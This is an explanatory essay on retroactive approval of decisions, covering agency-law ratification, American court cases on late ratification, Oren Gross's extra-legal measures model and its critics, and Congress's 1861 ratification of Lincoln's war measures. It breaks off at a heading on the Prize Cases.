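# Approving and reviewing fast decisions after they are made

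## What it means to approve a decision after it has been made

After-the-fact approval is consent given once someone has already acted. Governments have relied on it in wars and financial crises, when presidents or ministers acted before a parliament could vote, and developers of artificial intelligence now sometimes act before any legislature or court has considered the matter. The approval can come from lawmakers, judges, a superior official or voters. It may make the decision lawful, protect the people who made it, or do little more than record that a review took place. Critics suspect that approvers cannot refuse once the action has been taken.

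A minor American lawsuit illustrates the problem. In October 1993 a federal appeals court ruled that the makeup of the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign-finance law, was unconstitutional because representatives of Congress sat on it as nonvoting members. The FEC had 90 days to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. It filed on 18 January 1994, two days before the deadline, but without permission from the Solicitor General, who conducts the government's cases in that court. The Solicitor General gave permission in a letter dated 26 May, four months after the deadline. In *Federal Election Commission v. NRA Political Victory Fund* (1994), seven Supreme Court justices held that the letter came too late and dismissed the case.

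The FEC filed without permission because its lawyers maintained that they needed none, not because it lacked time. Still, the dates show why haste causes trouble. A filing deadline, a bank run or an invasion can require a decision before the people entitled to approve it can be found, briefed and, if there are several hundred of them, assembled. An official who runs out of time must act alone or lose the chance to act. If the official acts, the approver later has to judge the decision in circumstances it has already changed. In January the Solicitor General could have considered whether to file, but by late May he could only approve or disown the FEC's filing.

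### Permission, ratification, indemnity, review, accountability

In a more ordinary case, a man asks an agent to find buyers for his house and then goes abroad. An offer of $400,000 arrives, good until six o'clock that evening. The agent cannot reach him and signs the contract of sale in his name.

Authorisation is permission given before an act by someone entitled to give it. The agent would have had it if the client had left her a signed paper letting her accept anything above $390,000. Ratification is approval given after an act and meant to have the same effect as prior authorisation. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency* quotes a definition in which ratifying a past act gives it effect "as if done by an agent acting with actual authority". The institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and professors that publishes summaries of American case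 law. If the client comes home and says "fine, I'll take it", the law treats the sale as his from the day she signed.

An indemnity act is a statute that protects people from legal liability for unlawful acts already done. It sometimes makes those acts lawful too, but it can also leave them unlawful. The client's nearest equivalent would be to promise not to sue the agent, which he could do while refusing to hand over the house.

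In a review, someone such as a court, an auditor or a commission of inquiry examines a decision after it has been made. The client's lawyer might read the file and conclude that the price was poor, but that opinion neither binds the client to the sale nor frees him from it. Courts can often annul the decisions they review, while auditors can usually only report their findings.

Accountability is hard to define. Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht, complained in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He narrowed it to a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court, an audit office or even a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. Publishing documents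 does not meet this definition, because no particular body has to question anyone about them. Neither does consulting the public beforehand, because the actor has not yet done anything to answer for.

Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences, and some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens includes them because, he argues, the possibility of a sanction, even one that is never imposed, distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. He chose the mild word "consequences" because many ombudsmen get people redress without having the power to punish anyone. A veto counts as a consequence, and so does pressure from a third party, as when an audit office exposes waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. Although accountability looks backward, officials who expect a bad verdict tend to change their plans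 in advance.

By these definitions, ratification and accountability can each happen without the other. A client who knows the facts and signs without comment has ratified the sale but held nobody to account. A client who refuses the sale, questions the agent and dismisses her has held her to account without ratifying the sale. Oren Gross, a legal scholar, has proposed that officials in a grave emergency openly break the law and then submit to the public's judgement. Under his proposal, a single verdict would both settle whether the public ratifies the act and hold the officials to account.

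### When a late yes counts

Private agency law, the rules on when one person's acts bind another, has long dealt with approval after the fact because agents often exceed their authority. Its conditions for such approval are fairly strict.

A person who ratifies a decision must know the material facts. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, requires "a conscious and affirmative decision" by someone with full knowledge of the relevant events. California's version, in Justia's *CACI No. 3710. Ratification*, extends the requirement to approval that a court infers from conduct, and it bars the principal (the person for whom the agent acts) from approving only the agreeable part of a transaction. An approval too open-ended for anyone to tell what it covers does not count either.

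The ratifier must also have been able to authorise the act when it happened. A neighbour, however well informed, cannot ratify the sale of the client's house.

A person who approves an act done on his behalf must still be able to do that act himself at the moment of approval. The Supreme Court stated this rule in *Cook v. Tullis* in 1874 to protect third parties, who may have acquired rights in the meantime. If a client abroad sells his house to his sister, unaware that his agent has already contracted to sell it to someone else, he cannot take it back from her by approving the agent's contract. Later judges have read the rule as requiring that the person approving still have the power to reconsider the act and refuse it.

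If an act must be done by a certain date to affect someone else's rights, it must also be approved by that date.

### From private agents to public officials

These rules defeated the FEC's petition. Chief Justice Rehnquist thought that the law of agency governed at least presumptively, and added that a Solicitor General who could approve late filings could extend Congress's 90-day deadline indefinitely. The U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged that lower courts had split on such matters. An Arizona court had refused to let a city council ratify a police chief's firing of an officer who had already sued, while a New Jersey court had let a city ratify a lawsuit after the deadline for bringing it had passed. Justice Stevens, the only dissenter, thought that the FEC had needed no permission at all. He argued that Congress created it after Watergate to police elections free of presidential influence,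 and was unlikely to have made it depend on the president's lawyers. His objection matters because requiring approval can limit a body's independence as well as guard against bad decisions.

Courts then became more lenient. The FEC removed its congressional members and ratified its earlier decision to sue a database company named Legi-Tech. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, accepted this in 1996 (Poon, 2023, *Ratification of Rules as Retroactive Rulemaking*). The judges conceded that they had no ideal remedy, but thought it "virtually inconceivable" that the commission would drop the matter if they made it start over. The result was sensible, but the argument is strange, because the court let the commission skip a new decision on the grounds that the outcome was almost certain.

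The Third Circuit's *Advanced Disposal Services East, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (2016) went further. The board, which oversees union elections, lacked enough lawfully appointed members from January 2012 to August 2013. During that time it made Dennis Walsh a regional director. In April 2014 Walsh ran an election at a waste-collection company, which the union won by 60 votes to 58. That July, a board with enough lawfully appointed members approved his appointment. Twelve days later Walsh affirmed "any and all actions taken by me or on my behalf" in the period, without mentioning the election.

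The judges required that an approver still have the authority to make the decision, know fully what was decided, and affirm it in a "detached and considered" way. They found that Walsh met all three requirements. He had full knowledge because the decision was his own. On detachment, they relied on the presumption that officials do their jobs properly, which left the company to prove otherwise, and on a complaint Walsh filed against the company the following February, in which he took the election's validity for granted. They also fairly pointed out that the company never claimed the faulty appointment had changed how Walsh ran the vote, and simply wanted another election. Even so, Walsh approved his own work in a single sentence, which shows very little detachment.

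Disputes over agency rules matter more because a rule binds thousands of people who were never party to a lawsuit. A career employee of the Food and Drug Administration issued the rule that brought vaping products under federal tobacco law. Vape sellers sued, arguing that only a properly appointed officer could use that power. An FDA commissioner then ratified the rule, and in 2020, in *Moose Jooce v. FDA*, the D.C. Circuit found that the commissioner had made an independent judgement and rejected the challenge. Poon, who with colleagues represented the sellers, objects that a commissioner had caused the problem by delegating the power to the employee, and that ratification saved the one rule under attack but kept judges from ruling on the delegation, so the practice could continue.

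Poon also objects to applying such a rule to people who broke it before it was ratified. Ratification retroactively gives force to a rule that was void when they acted, so Poon argues that an agency should need express permission from Congress to do this. The argument is good, but the situation may not have arisen yet, since Poon found no decision in which a court accepted a ratified rule against someone defending themselves over past conduct.

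The strict version has come up again in a much more prominent case. On 22 September 2025 the US Attorney General installed Lindsey Halligan as interim chief federal prosecutor for eastern Virginia. Three days later Halligan, appearing alone before a grand jury, obtained an indictment of James Comey, a former director of the FBI. The time limit for charging him expired five days after that. The Attorney General ratified Halligan's actions on 31 October. According to Vandergriff and Moore (2025), government lawyers argued in *United States v. Comey* that the ratification cured any defect and applied retroactively to the original filing.

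Judge Cameron Currie disagreed in the Eastern District of Virginia's *US v Comey* (2025), holding that Halligan's appointment was unlawful and that the ratification was ineffective for two reasons. The Attorney General could not have sent someone who was not a government attorney into the grand jury room in September, and the time for bringing the charges had run out by 31 October. If the ratification were valid, she wrote, the government could send in "any private citizen off the street" and approve their actions later. An appeals court took up the government's challenge on 15 September 2026, as Goudsward (2026) reported in *US appeals court to hear DOJ bid to revive cases against Trump*. Two of its three judges seemed to agree that the appointment doomed the case, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Appears Split On Reviving Comey, James Indictments*.

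### Five questions

Courts ask whether a late approval binds. For judging whether it tested the decision or merely endorsed it, their conditions need some stretching, and they turn into five questions:

1. Was the act disclosed in full?
2. Could the approver refuse?
3. Would refusal have changed anything?
4. Was the approver independent of the actor?
5. Did anyone bear a cost for a wrong decision?

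The questions about disclosure and the ability to refuse come almost directly from agency law. The question of what a refusal would change extends the timing rule to practical deadlines as well as legal ones. The question about independence applies the Third Circuit's standard of "detached" judgement more strictly than the court did. The question about cost comes from Bovens, because the law of ratification is little help there.

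In the house example, the client returns after three months, and the agent tells him the price and the date. She leaves out that a rival bidder offered $420,000 and wanted the weekend to arrange a loan, and that the buyer is her business partner. If he approves the sale based on that account, he has approved a different sale from the one she made. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) lets a client consent to an agent's disloyal conduct only if the agent discloses every material fact that she knows, or should know, would affect his judgement.

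If the agent confesses everything, the client probably has the legal right to refuse the sale. Where the law requires a signed document to prove an agent's authority, the institute's rule is that a client who did not sign one is not bound, unless he led the buyer to rely on the agent.

When a client is asked to approve the sale of his house after the signing, whether refusing would do him any good depends on how much time has passed. Two days after the signing, he could have undone the sale with a phone call. After three months, the buyer has moved in and torn out the kitchen, and the client has used the money to pay off his mortgage. He could win the house back after a year in court, but most people in his place would approve the sale. They would be approving it because it is hard to reverse, when they should be judging it on its merits, and the same thing happens in legislatures.

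A client who approves a deal his agent has already made is independent of the agent, and he bears the loss if the price was bad. The approval would mean less if the agent's sister managed the client's affairs and gave it for him, though her signature might satisfy every formality. A parliamentary majority voting on what its own ministers did is less independent than the client but more independent than the sister, and the loss often falls on people who have no vote in the matter.

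By signing without permission, the agent broke her duty to stay within her authority, and the client could claim the missing $20,000 from her. If he ratifies the sale, the law treats it as authorised all along, so he usually loses that claim, and she may even collect her commission. He can still dismiss her, even though the sale stands.

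## Acting outside the law and asking for approval afterwards

In *Chaos and Rules*, Oren Gross (2003) proposed that officials in a grave emergency break the law openly and then submit to the public's judgement, just as an agent who oversteps her authority has to tell her client what she did and accept his decision. He set out this "extra-legal measures model" while the United States was creating military tribunals and widening surveillance after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The model covers only acts that an official believes necessary to save the country from calamity.

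### How the model works

Gross assumes that emergencies call for extraordinary measures, that constitutional arguments have never done much to restrain a government facing one, and that emergency measures will probably seep into ordinary law and stay there after the emergency ends. Good evidence supports the last assumption. In 1974 a US Senate committee reported that the country had been in a nearly continuous state of emergency since 1933, with almost 470 emergency laws still in force. Israeli officials grew so used to ending strikes with emergency orders that they often skipped negotiations, even when nothing was urgent.

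Given these assumptions, Gross finds fault with both usual approaches. Under "business as usual", the law stays the same in war and peace. He likes its clear rules but thinks it naive or hypocritical, because governments will take the forbidden measures anyway. Under what he calls accommodation, the law bends to fit the crisis: judges read rights more narrowly, legislatures pass special statutes, or presidents claim powers they find implied in the constitution. He considers this more realistic, but thinks it encourages emergency powers to seep into ordinary use, since officials can easily reuse a lawful exception.

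Gross illustrates the difference with an extreme case. Police are certain that a suspect they are holding has planted a bomb in a crowded shopping mall. The suspect will not say where it is, there may be no time to evacuate, and the police are convinced that torture would produce the answer. Gross admits that every detail is open to dispute, starting with how the police could be so sure, but he assumes they would use torture whatever the law said. He predicts they would afterwards deny it or argue that necessity made it lawful. They might also ask a judge for a torture warrant beforehand to protect themselves. Gross would keep the ban on torture absolute. An officer who broke it would have to announce what she had done, and the public, directly or through its representatives, would decide what happened to her.

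An officer who acts outside the law might lose her job, face a lawsuit or go to prison. The public's representatives could also spare her. A legislature might pass an act protecting her, a prosecutor might decline to charge her, a jury might acquit her against the evidence, or a president might pardon her. For elected officials, Gross also counts re-election as approval if the act was a major issue in the campaign. If the public decides nothing, that counts as a refusal, and the officer remains legally liable. In practice, though, public indifference would probably protect her, because somebody has to bring the prosecution.

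Ratification may only excuse the officer, or it may make the act lawful. Gross would have this decided case by case. Ratification does not necessarily prevent the victim from obtaining compensation.

Gross bases his argument on a distinction from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. The "obvious question" is which option would have the best results. The "tragic question" is whether any of the options is free of serious moral wrong. Torturing the suspect might have the best results and still be a wrong for which somebody must answer. Gross thinks that most discussions of emergencies either ignore the tragic question or assume that the obvious one settles it. In his model, the officer has to consider both questions on the spot, but the public makes the final judgment.

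The delay between act and verdict also helps deter officers from breaking the law, because an officer who cannot be sure of forgiveness has to consider the possible punishment. Suppose she faces a judgement of $1 million. If she thinks the legislature will refuse to rescue her one time in four, the expected cost is $250,000. If she thinks it will refuse one time in a hundred, the expected cost is $10,000. The deterrent therefore depends on a real chance of refusal. Gross adds that she faces other burdens even when approval is likely. She has to publicly justify a crime, and approval at home does not bind foreign courts, which may prosecute torture because international law allows no exceptions to the ban.

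### Locke, Jefferson and dirty hands

John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, argued that rulers have a power he called prerogative, which lets them act for the public good "without the prescription of the Law, and sometimes even against it", because legislatures are slow and cannot foresee everything. Locke assumed that the people consent to this tacitly and in advance. If a ruler abuses the power, the people have no judge on earth to turn to and can only "appeal to Heaven", by which Locke meant revolt. Gross keeps the power but replaces this blanket consent with explicit approval of a particular act afterwards. This is a large improvement because it gives the public a way to respond short of revolution.

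Thomas Jefferson came closer to the model. In 1803 he agreed to buy the Louisiana territory from France, although he believed that the constitution gave the federal government no power to buy it. He wrote to John Breckinridge that August that the executive had "done an act beyond the Constitution" and that Congress must ratify and pay for it. He compared himself to a guardian who makes a good bargain for a child without authority. When the child grows up, the guardian explains that he acted for the child's good and claims no right to bind him. If the child disowns the deal, the guardian "must get out of the scrape" as best he can.

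The comparison makes clear who bears the risk, and Congress could have refused, since it had not yet voted the money. But Jefferson made his confession in a private letter, as Gross concedes. He was more open in 1807, after a British frigate attacked the American ship Chesapeake while Congress was in recess. He bought munitions with money Congress had not granted, then told Congress what he had spent and why waiting would have been dangerous, and asked it to approve the spending.

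The moral side of the model comes from an essay on "dirty hands" by Michael Walzer, an American political philosopher. Walzer argued that a moral politician does what the country needs, even when it is immoral, and admits that it was wrong. A decent private person would refuse to do it, and an immoral politician would do it and pretend that his hands were clean. Walzer thought that, if anyone could enforce moral rules, we would honour the moral politician for the good he did and punish him for the bad. Gross proposes that the public act as the enforcer and allows it to forgive.

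### Captain Little's bill

Gross's best worked example is George Little, captain of the USS Boston. During hostilities with France at the end of the eighteenth century, Congress let President John Adams order the navy to seize ships sailing to French ports, but Adams told his captains to seize ships sailing from them as well. Little helped capture the Flying Fish, a merchant ship flying the flag of neutral Denmark. It was coming from a French port, so the president's order to seize it went beyond the statute.

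In *Little v. Barreme* (1804) the Supreme Court upheld damages against Captain Little personally for a seizure he had made under orders. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that he had at first leaned strongly towards excusing him, but concluded that the president's instructions could not "legalize an act which, without those instructions, would have been a plain trespass". In January 1807 Congress repaid Little the damages, interest and charges out of the Treasury, but did not declare the seizure lawful. If Congress had refused, Little would have had to bear the loss himself.

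Congress's approval was a fairly good one because the lawsuit had brought out the facts, Congress was independent of the captain, and a refusal would have cost him a great deal. The owner of the Flying Fish kept the money whether or not Congress approved. But the case is an odd example of an official choosing to break the law, because Little was obeying an order and had nothing to confess, while Adams, who gave the order, paid nothing. The act was also easy to put right, because money can largely make up for the wrongful seizure of a ship.

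General Andrew Jackson is a better example of someone who knowingly broke the law. In New Orleans in early 1815, he ignored a judge's writ of habeas corpus, an order to bring a prisoner before the court, and then locked up the judge. The judge fined him $1,000 for contempt, which Jackson paid himself, and President Madison refused to approve what he had done. Congress returned the fine with interest 29 years later, after Jackson had served two terms as president, but he could not have counted on that in 1815, so he risked a real penalty.

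### Would officials admit it?

The model depends on candour, but Karin Loevy argues in *An Introduction to the Theory of Crisis Containment* that it is unrealistic to expect officials to declare their own conduct illegal. Gross's own material supports her. His imaginary police deny the torture, Jefferson confessed to a correspondent, and presidents since Lincoln, by Gross's account, have invariably claimed that the constitution already gave them the power they used. An official who admits illegality gives up the best defence available in court. Gross also credits the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer with the logical objection that if an emergency can override the law, it can presumably override the duty to confess. Gross does not answer this objection.

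Gross answers that officials in a country with an old and respected constitution feel uneasy about breaking it, and that having to explain themselves later makes them more careful. This is probably true of conscientious officials, but the main worry is the less conscientious ones.

A better answer is that officials have a reason to confess only when judges, like Marshall, reject weak arguments that an act was legal. Gross expects judges to be stricter under his model, because they would know that officials could still act in a true catastrophe and that a firm ruling would not leave the country defenceless. That may be right, but the model then depends on courts ruling against governments in a crisis, and his second assumption was that constitutional arguments rarely stop governments.

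It is also doubtful that officials would be uncertain of indemnity. David Dyzenhaus, a legal philosopher at the University of Toronto and Gross's most persistent critic, argues in *The Constitution of Law* that officials who follow the model will come to expect an indemnity act, and rightly so. Their expected cost then falls from $250,000 towards $10,000. Since *Bivens*, a Supreme Court case of 1971, people have been able to sue federal officials personally for violating certain constitutional rights, and Gross treats these suits as a modern parallel to Little's case. He concedes that the government now pays its employees' bills almost automatically, but says that the basic logic of personal liability remains intact. It is hard to agree, because personal liability was meant to deter officials, and it deters them very little when the government pays.

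### Does illegal action leave the law clean?

Gross's strongest argument against accommodation comes from a dissent. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld a military order that excluded Americans of Japanese descent from the West Coast. Justice Robert Jackson thought the order was unlikely to outlast the war, but a judicial opinion finding it constitutional would last, and the principle would lie about "like a loaded weapon" for any official with a plausible claim of urgent need. Gross concludes that if a government must do such things, it should do them illegally, because the act is then recorded as a violation and admitting it acknowledges the rule.

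Loevy reports the objection that illegal action can gradually become part of the law, just as lawful action does. Locke had already raised this worry, repeating the saying that the reigns of good princes were the most dangerous to liberty, because worse successors cited the good princes' actions as precedent. Gross grants that an illegal act may set a political precedent but insists that it cannot become a legal one without the public's informed participation.

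That protection is weaker than it sounds, because ratification can itself bring the breach into the law. Gross accepts that ratification may take the form of a statute, or even amount to an informal change in the constitution. A breach legalised this way has a popular endorsement that no emergency regulation ever had. The risk therefore depends largely on the kind of approval the official gets. The 1807 act paid one man's debt and changed no rule, so it left almost nothing for a later captain to cite. An act declaring all such seizures lawful would have set the kind of precedent that Gross wants to avoid.

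### Whose good, and whose verdict

Gross explains the obvious question in terms of "the greatest good for the greatest number", the formula of utilitarianism, which holds that the right act produces the most total welfare. McCardle (2022), in *Extra-Positive Legal Measures*, objects that the model thereby assumes a contested moral theory without defending it. Many people think that a person's rights limit what others may do to him, however many would benefit. Others doubt that liberty and security can be measured in the same unit and traded against each other. A total also does not show who bears the burden, as when a government imprisons one suspect to protect the majority from a risk.

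The charge is about half right. The tragic question is meant to keep such objections in view after the consequences have been weighed, and a public that thinks torture is always wrong can refuse to approve it afterwards. But the official acts on that weighing, and the police have already tortured the suspect by the time anyone takes up the tragic question.

McCardle would have judges decide instead. They would ask whether the crisis was imminent and evident, whether there was any realistic alternative, how badly the measure violated fundamental principles such as due process and the right to life, and whether the need justified the violation. An act that met this test would be lawful even if it broke a statute. He attributes this view to Locke, who described the public good as a "fundamental law of nature and government", so that a ruler who broke a statute for its sake remained under a higher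 law. The final step still weighs gains against losses, although it counts rights as more than welfare and has someone with no stake in the result do the weighing. The test also requires judges to rule on facts that the government knows better than they do.

A harder problem for Gross is who counts as "the public." Foreign detainees cannot vote, citizens in an unpopular minority are outvoted, and the people who approve an emergency measure are usually the ones it protected. An official who targets a group that most voters fear can therefore be fairly confident of approval, so the deterrent is weakest where the danger is greatest. Gross cites a similar warning from the constitutional scholar Henry Monaghan, who thought that politics would almost always sustain a popular president at a minority's expense.

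Gross considers barring the public from ratifying violations of certain rights, but he decides that this would conflict with a theory in which the people have the final say. He relies instead on the judge Learned Hand's view that no constitution or court can save liberty once it has died in people's hearts. This will do little to reassure an outvoted minority, since the majority may still value liberty while approving violations of the minority's rights.

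Under the model, lawsuits protect victims better because they don't depend on votes. The owner of the Flying Fish, a foreign-flagged ship, won in an American court without needing Congress's sympathy. McCardle replies that victims want more than money. A final judgement gives them public recognition that the state wronged them, and it loses much of its value if a legislature can respond to an angry press by excusing the wrongdoer. His point applies fully to an indemnity act that wipes out the victim's claim, as some British ones have done. It applies less to what Congress did for Little, because the judgement stood and the owner kept his damages. A version of the model that allowed only relief like Little's would be fairer to victims, and probably less attractive to officials.

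### Staying inside the law

Dyzenhaus thinks governments need not choose between breaking the law and corrupting it. He distinguishes rule by law, in which the government can point to some statute for whatever it does, from the rule of law, in which its acts must also respect principles such as a fair hearing. He shares Gross's contempt for emergency powers that merely look legal. He uses "black hole" for a space where the law places no limits on officials, and "grey hole" for one where the limits are too weak to help a prisoner contest his detention. He considers grey holes worse because they let a government do as it pleases while claiming credit for acting legally.

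Dyzenhaus takes his cautionary example from South Africa. A 1963 statute let the police hold people for interrogation for up to ninety days without saying how they were to be treated. Two Cape judges ruled that Albie Sachs, a detainee who later sat on the country's Constitutional Court, could not be denied reading matter, because parliament was unlikely to have wanted to punish an unconvicted man. The highest court reversed them in *Rossouw v. Sachs* (1964), reasoning that the statute was meant to pressure detainees to talk. Dyzenhaus argues that this decision encouraged the security forces to believe they could torture detainees with impunity. The Cape judges had reached a humane result from the same statute and common law, without anyone breaking the law.

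Dyzenhaus also wants institutions built for the purpose. Loevy cites his example of Britain's Special Immigration Appeals Commission, a tribunal that hears immigration appeals involving national security. Dyzenhaus holds that legislators, ministers and judges all have a duty to keep emergency action within legal principles. If legislators and ministers refuse, judges can at least say so. He compares judges in that role to weathermen, who can warn of storms but cannot stop them.

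The weak point in Dyzenhaus's argument is the judges' record, which he describes as at best ambiguous and at worst dismal. South Africa's highest court could rely on a British wartime precedent, *Liversidge v. Anderson* (1942), in which the House of Lords had accepted a minister's word that a detainee was dangerous. Dyzenhaus can rightly reply that these judges' failure to apply the law does not prove that it could not have been applied. Still, someone designing a system for the next emergency has to plan for the judges who will probably be sitting.

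Dyzenhaus also objects to Gross on principle. In a later essay, *The compulsion of legality* (2009), published in a volume edited by Victor Ramraj, he argued that if we give up on governing through law in an emergency, either law becomes a veneer over what powerful people do or we have to admit that nothing ultimately constrains the sovereign.

### Gross's later answers and Tushnet's alternative

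Gross and Ní Aoláin (2006), in *Models of extra-legality*, distinguish Gross's extra-legal measures model from political realism, the view that law has little bearing on how states pursue power. Their example of realism is Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, who said of the American blockade of Cuba in 1962 that "the survival of states is not a matter of law". By contrast, an official who follows the extra-legal measures model says that the law did apply, that she broke it, and that she is ready to answer for it.

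In a 2005 essay, Gross also cited A. V. Dicey, the Victorian constitutional lawyer, in support. Dicey accepted that officials might have to break the law in a crisis and thought that those who did so in good faith should be entitled to an indemnity act. But Dyzenhaus points out that Dicey never recommended illegality as a policy and preferred statutes under which judges could check that officials had acted in a "spirit of legality". Gross also relies on officials' uncertainty about whether they will be indemnified to deter them from breaking the law, and an entitlement to indemnity would remove that uncertainty.

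The same essay suggested that Locke's prerogative, and perhaps Gross's own model, might lie inside the constitution after all. This would answer the complaint that Gross leaves emergencies to lawless power, but he immediately saw that a constitutional power to ignore the constitution's limits would have no limits.

As Loevy summarises him, the American constitutional scholar Mark Tushnet agrees with Gross that emergency measures which pass for lawful are often unlimited power in disguise. But he does not believe that legal procedures after the event will restrain anyone, so he drops that part of Gross's remedy and relies on ordinary politics, with citizens mobilised to resist abuses. Because this approach does not depend on punishment in court, it avoids the problem of an indemnity act that everyone expects. It also requires far more of voters and offers little to people who have no vote,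 such as the owner of the Flying Fish, who won his money in court.

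## How Congress ratified Lincoln's war measures of 1861

Congress was not in session for the first twelve weeks of the American Civil War. During that time, President Abraham Lincoln raised an army, blockaded the southern coast and let his generals hold prisoners without a court hearing. When Congress met in July 1861, he asked it to approve some of these measures. Legislators readily approved the army's expansion but argued for a month about the detentions. A divided Supreme Court later considered the legal effect of their approval.

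### From Fort Sumter to the fourth of July

Confederate forces took Fort Sumter, a federal fort in Charleston harbour, on 13 April 1861. Two days later Lincoln called up militia, the states' part-time soldiers, and summoned Congress to a special session on 4 July, eighty days away. He kept issuing orders in the meantime, including some that suspended habeas corpus, a prisoner's right to a court hearing. The American Annual Cyclopaedia's *Congress of the United States, 1861* reprints a Senate resolution that lists all but the last of these measures.

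| Date in 1861 | What Lincoln ordered | Whose power it was |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April | 75,000 militia | The president's, under a 1795 statute |
| 19 and 27 April | Blockade of ports from Texas to Virginia | Disputed |
| 27 April | Power for General Winfield Scott to suspend habeas corpus between Philadelphia and Washington | Disputed |
| 3 May | 42,034 volunteers, 22,714 more regular soldiers, 18,000 more sailors | Congress's |
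| 10 May | Power to suspend habeas corpus on the Florida coast | Disputed |
| 2 July | Power to suspend habeas corpus as far north as New York | Disputed |

The first suspension of habeas corpus had an obvious military purpose. The railways to Washington ran through Baltimore, where a mob had attacked a Massachusetts regiment on its way to the capital. On 25 May troops in Maryland arrested John Merryman for recruiting and drilling a company for the Confederacy. Chief Justice Roger Taney ordered the general holding Merryman to bring him to court, but the general refused. In *Ex parte Merryman* Taney ruled that only Congress could suspend the writ, because the constitution deals with suspension where it sets out the powers of Congress and because the House of Commons had long ago taken the same power from the English king. According to Duelholm's *Lincoln's Suspension of the Writ of Habeas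 Corpus*, Lincoln ignored the ruling.

In his *July 4th Message to Congress*, Lincoln told the new session that the militia call and the blockade were strictly legal. He was less sure about his calls for extra soldiers and sailors, which he had made "whether strictly legal or not", trusting that Congress "would readily ratify them". He believed he had done nothing that Congress itself lacked the power to do.

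Lincoln handled his suspension of habeas corpus differently. He asked whether "all the laws but one" should go unexecuted to keep that one from being broken, which Gross quotes as the famous statement of the emergency dilemma. Then he denied that he had broken any law. The constitution allows suspension in a rebellion without saying who may order it, and Lincoln argued that the framers could not have wanted the danger to continue until Congress could meet. He left it to Congress's "better judgment" whether to legislate. He asked Congress to ratify only the measures for which he half admitted he had needed its permission.

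### What Congress had the power to approve

Lincoln's expansion of the army and navy was easy to ratify under the agency-law rule that people can ratify only what they could have authorised. The constitution gives Congress the power to raise armies and maintain a navy, so Congress could have authorised the expansion in April and could reasonably ratify it in August.

The blockade was harder to ratify than the president's orders to his own officers because it affected merchants' property. Congress could have closed the ports in advance, and on 13 July it passed an act letting the president ban trade with the rebel states and confiscate their ships. But by then the navy had already seized ships and cargoes, so approving those seizures meant taking property from its owners by a vote held after the capture.

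If Taney was right that only Congress could suspend habeas corpus, Congress had the power to do so in April, and it could arguably adopt the president's suspension later. But some senators thought that parts of what had happened were beyond anyone's power. Trusten Polk of Missouri complained that soldiers had taken Merryman from his family at night without a warrant, and that officials had seized private telegrams. If he was right that this violated the Bill of Rights, Congress could not have authorized it beforehand and so could not ratify it afterward.

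John Breckinridge of Kentucky went further and denied that Congress could cure any breach of the constitution. If a bare majority could declare an unconstitutional act valid, he argued, it could amend the constitution without following the amendment procedure and give future presidents any power it liked. His argument goes too far in the case of the soldiers, because the constitution does not forbid raising them and only determines who may decide to do so. It is a good argument against ratifying the arrests that Polk described.

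### Why the broad resolution failed

Early in the session Henry Wilson, a Massachusetts Republican, proposed a joint resolution declaring the listed measures "in all respects legal and valid". Republicans held 31 of the 50 Senate seats and 108 of the 183 House seats (Jenkins and Napolio, 2024), but the resolution never reached a final vote.

Some of the objections came from Lincoln's supporters. John Sherman of Ohio thought the militia call and the blockade were lawful, but believed that only Congress could enlarge the regular army or suspend habeas corpus. He said he would have done exactly what Lincoln did, but could not declare it legal under oath. Sherman was distinguishing between excusing an official and making the act lawful, as Gross later did in his model. Wilson's text offered only to make the acts lawful.

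Milton Latham of California wanted to approve the measures one at a time. He accepted the blockade, the volunteers and even the suspension of habeas corpus in Florida, which was in open rebellion. He rejected the suspension in Maryland, where voters had just elected loyal congressmen and nobody had shown the judges to be disloyal. He also rejected the larger regular army, because he thought volunteers would have done as well. Anthony Kennedy of Maryland said nobody had told him why the government had suspended the writ in any particular case in his state.

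Others doubted that a resolution was useful. Lot Morrill of Maine thought the president's acts were already valid, and complained that opponents were treating the proposal as a confession. Lyman Trumbull of Illinois asked whether a declaration could make an illegal act legal. He preferred to first pass a bill granting powers for the future, so that Congress would not excuse the president for using a power and then decline to give it to him.

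The delay embarrassed the majority. In July it had refused to give Polk a day to prepare a speech, but by August it was repeatedly postponing the resolution, as Polk pointed out. On 2 August the Senate voted 28 to 11 to take up the resolution, then refused, by 23 to 17, to send it to a committee. On 6 August, the last day of the session, it set the resolution aside for other business. Wilson might have won a direct vote, since 23 senators had opposed sending the resolution to a committee, but too many on his own side evidently wanted to avoid one.

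### One section in a pay bill

On 5 August Wilson took another route, moving to add a shorter ratification to a bill raising soldiers' pay. The Senate agreed by 37 votes to 5, according to Voteview, a database of congressional votes. The same day the House voted 74 to 19 against a motion by the Ohio Democrat Clement Vallandigham to strike a similar section from an army pay bill. These votes contradict the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center's statement that Congress approved Lincoln's request unanimously.

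Lincoln signed the act on 6 August. The text is in the U.S. Congress' *Public Acts of the Thirty-Seventh Congress of the United States*. Section 1 set a private's pay at thirteen dollars a month, and section 2 dealt with when volunteers' pay began. Section 3 covered the president's acts, proclamations and orders since 4 March "respecting the army and navy of the United States", and those about the militia and volunteers. It made them as valid as if Congress had given its "previous express authority and direction", which is almost exactly what ratification means in private law.

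The approval in section 3 took its wording almost unchanged from Wilson's resolution but dropped his list of measures, and with it any mention of habeas corpus. The more natural reading is that the act did not approve the suspensions, since the Senate had just spent a month failing to pass a text that named them. The Cyclopaedia's comment that the clause achieved the purpose of the resolution is therefore true of the measures to raise troops but not of the suspensions. A lawyer could still argue that section 3 covered the suspensions, because Lincoln had addressed them to army commanders. A marginal note in the statute book also refers to five numbered proclamations, which appear to include the one about Florida, but the note is an editor's addition and not part of the law.

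Attaching the ratifying clause to a pay rise looks like a trick, since few politicians want to vote against soldiers' wages in wartime. This mattered less than it might have, because members could oppose the clause without opposing the pay rise. Senators voted separately on adding it, and House members had a chance to remove a similar clause.

### The Prize Cases

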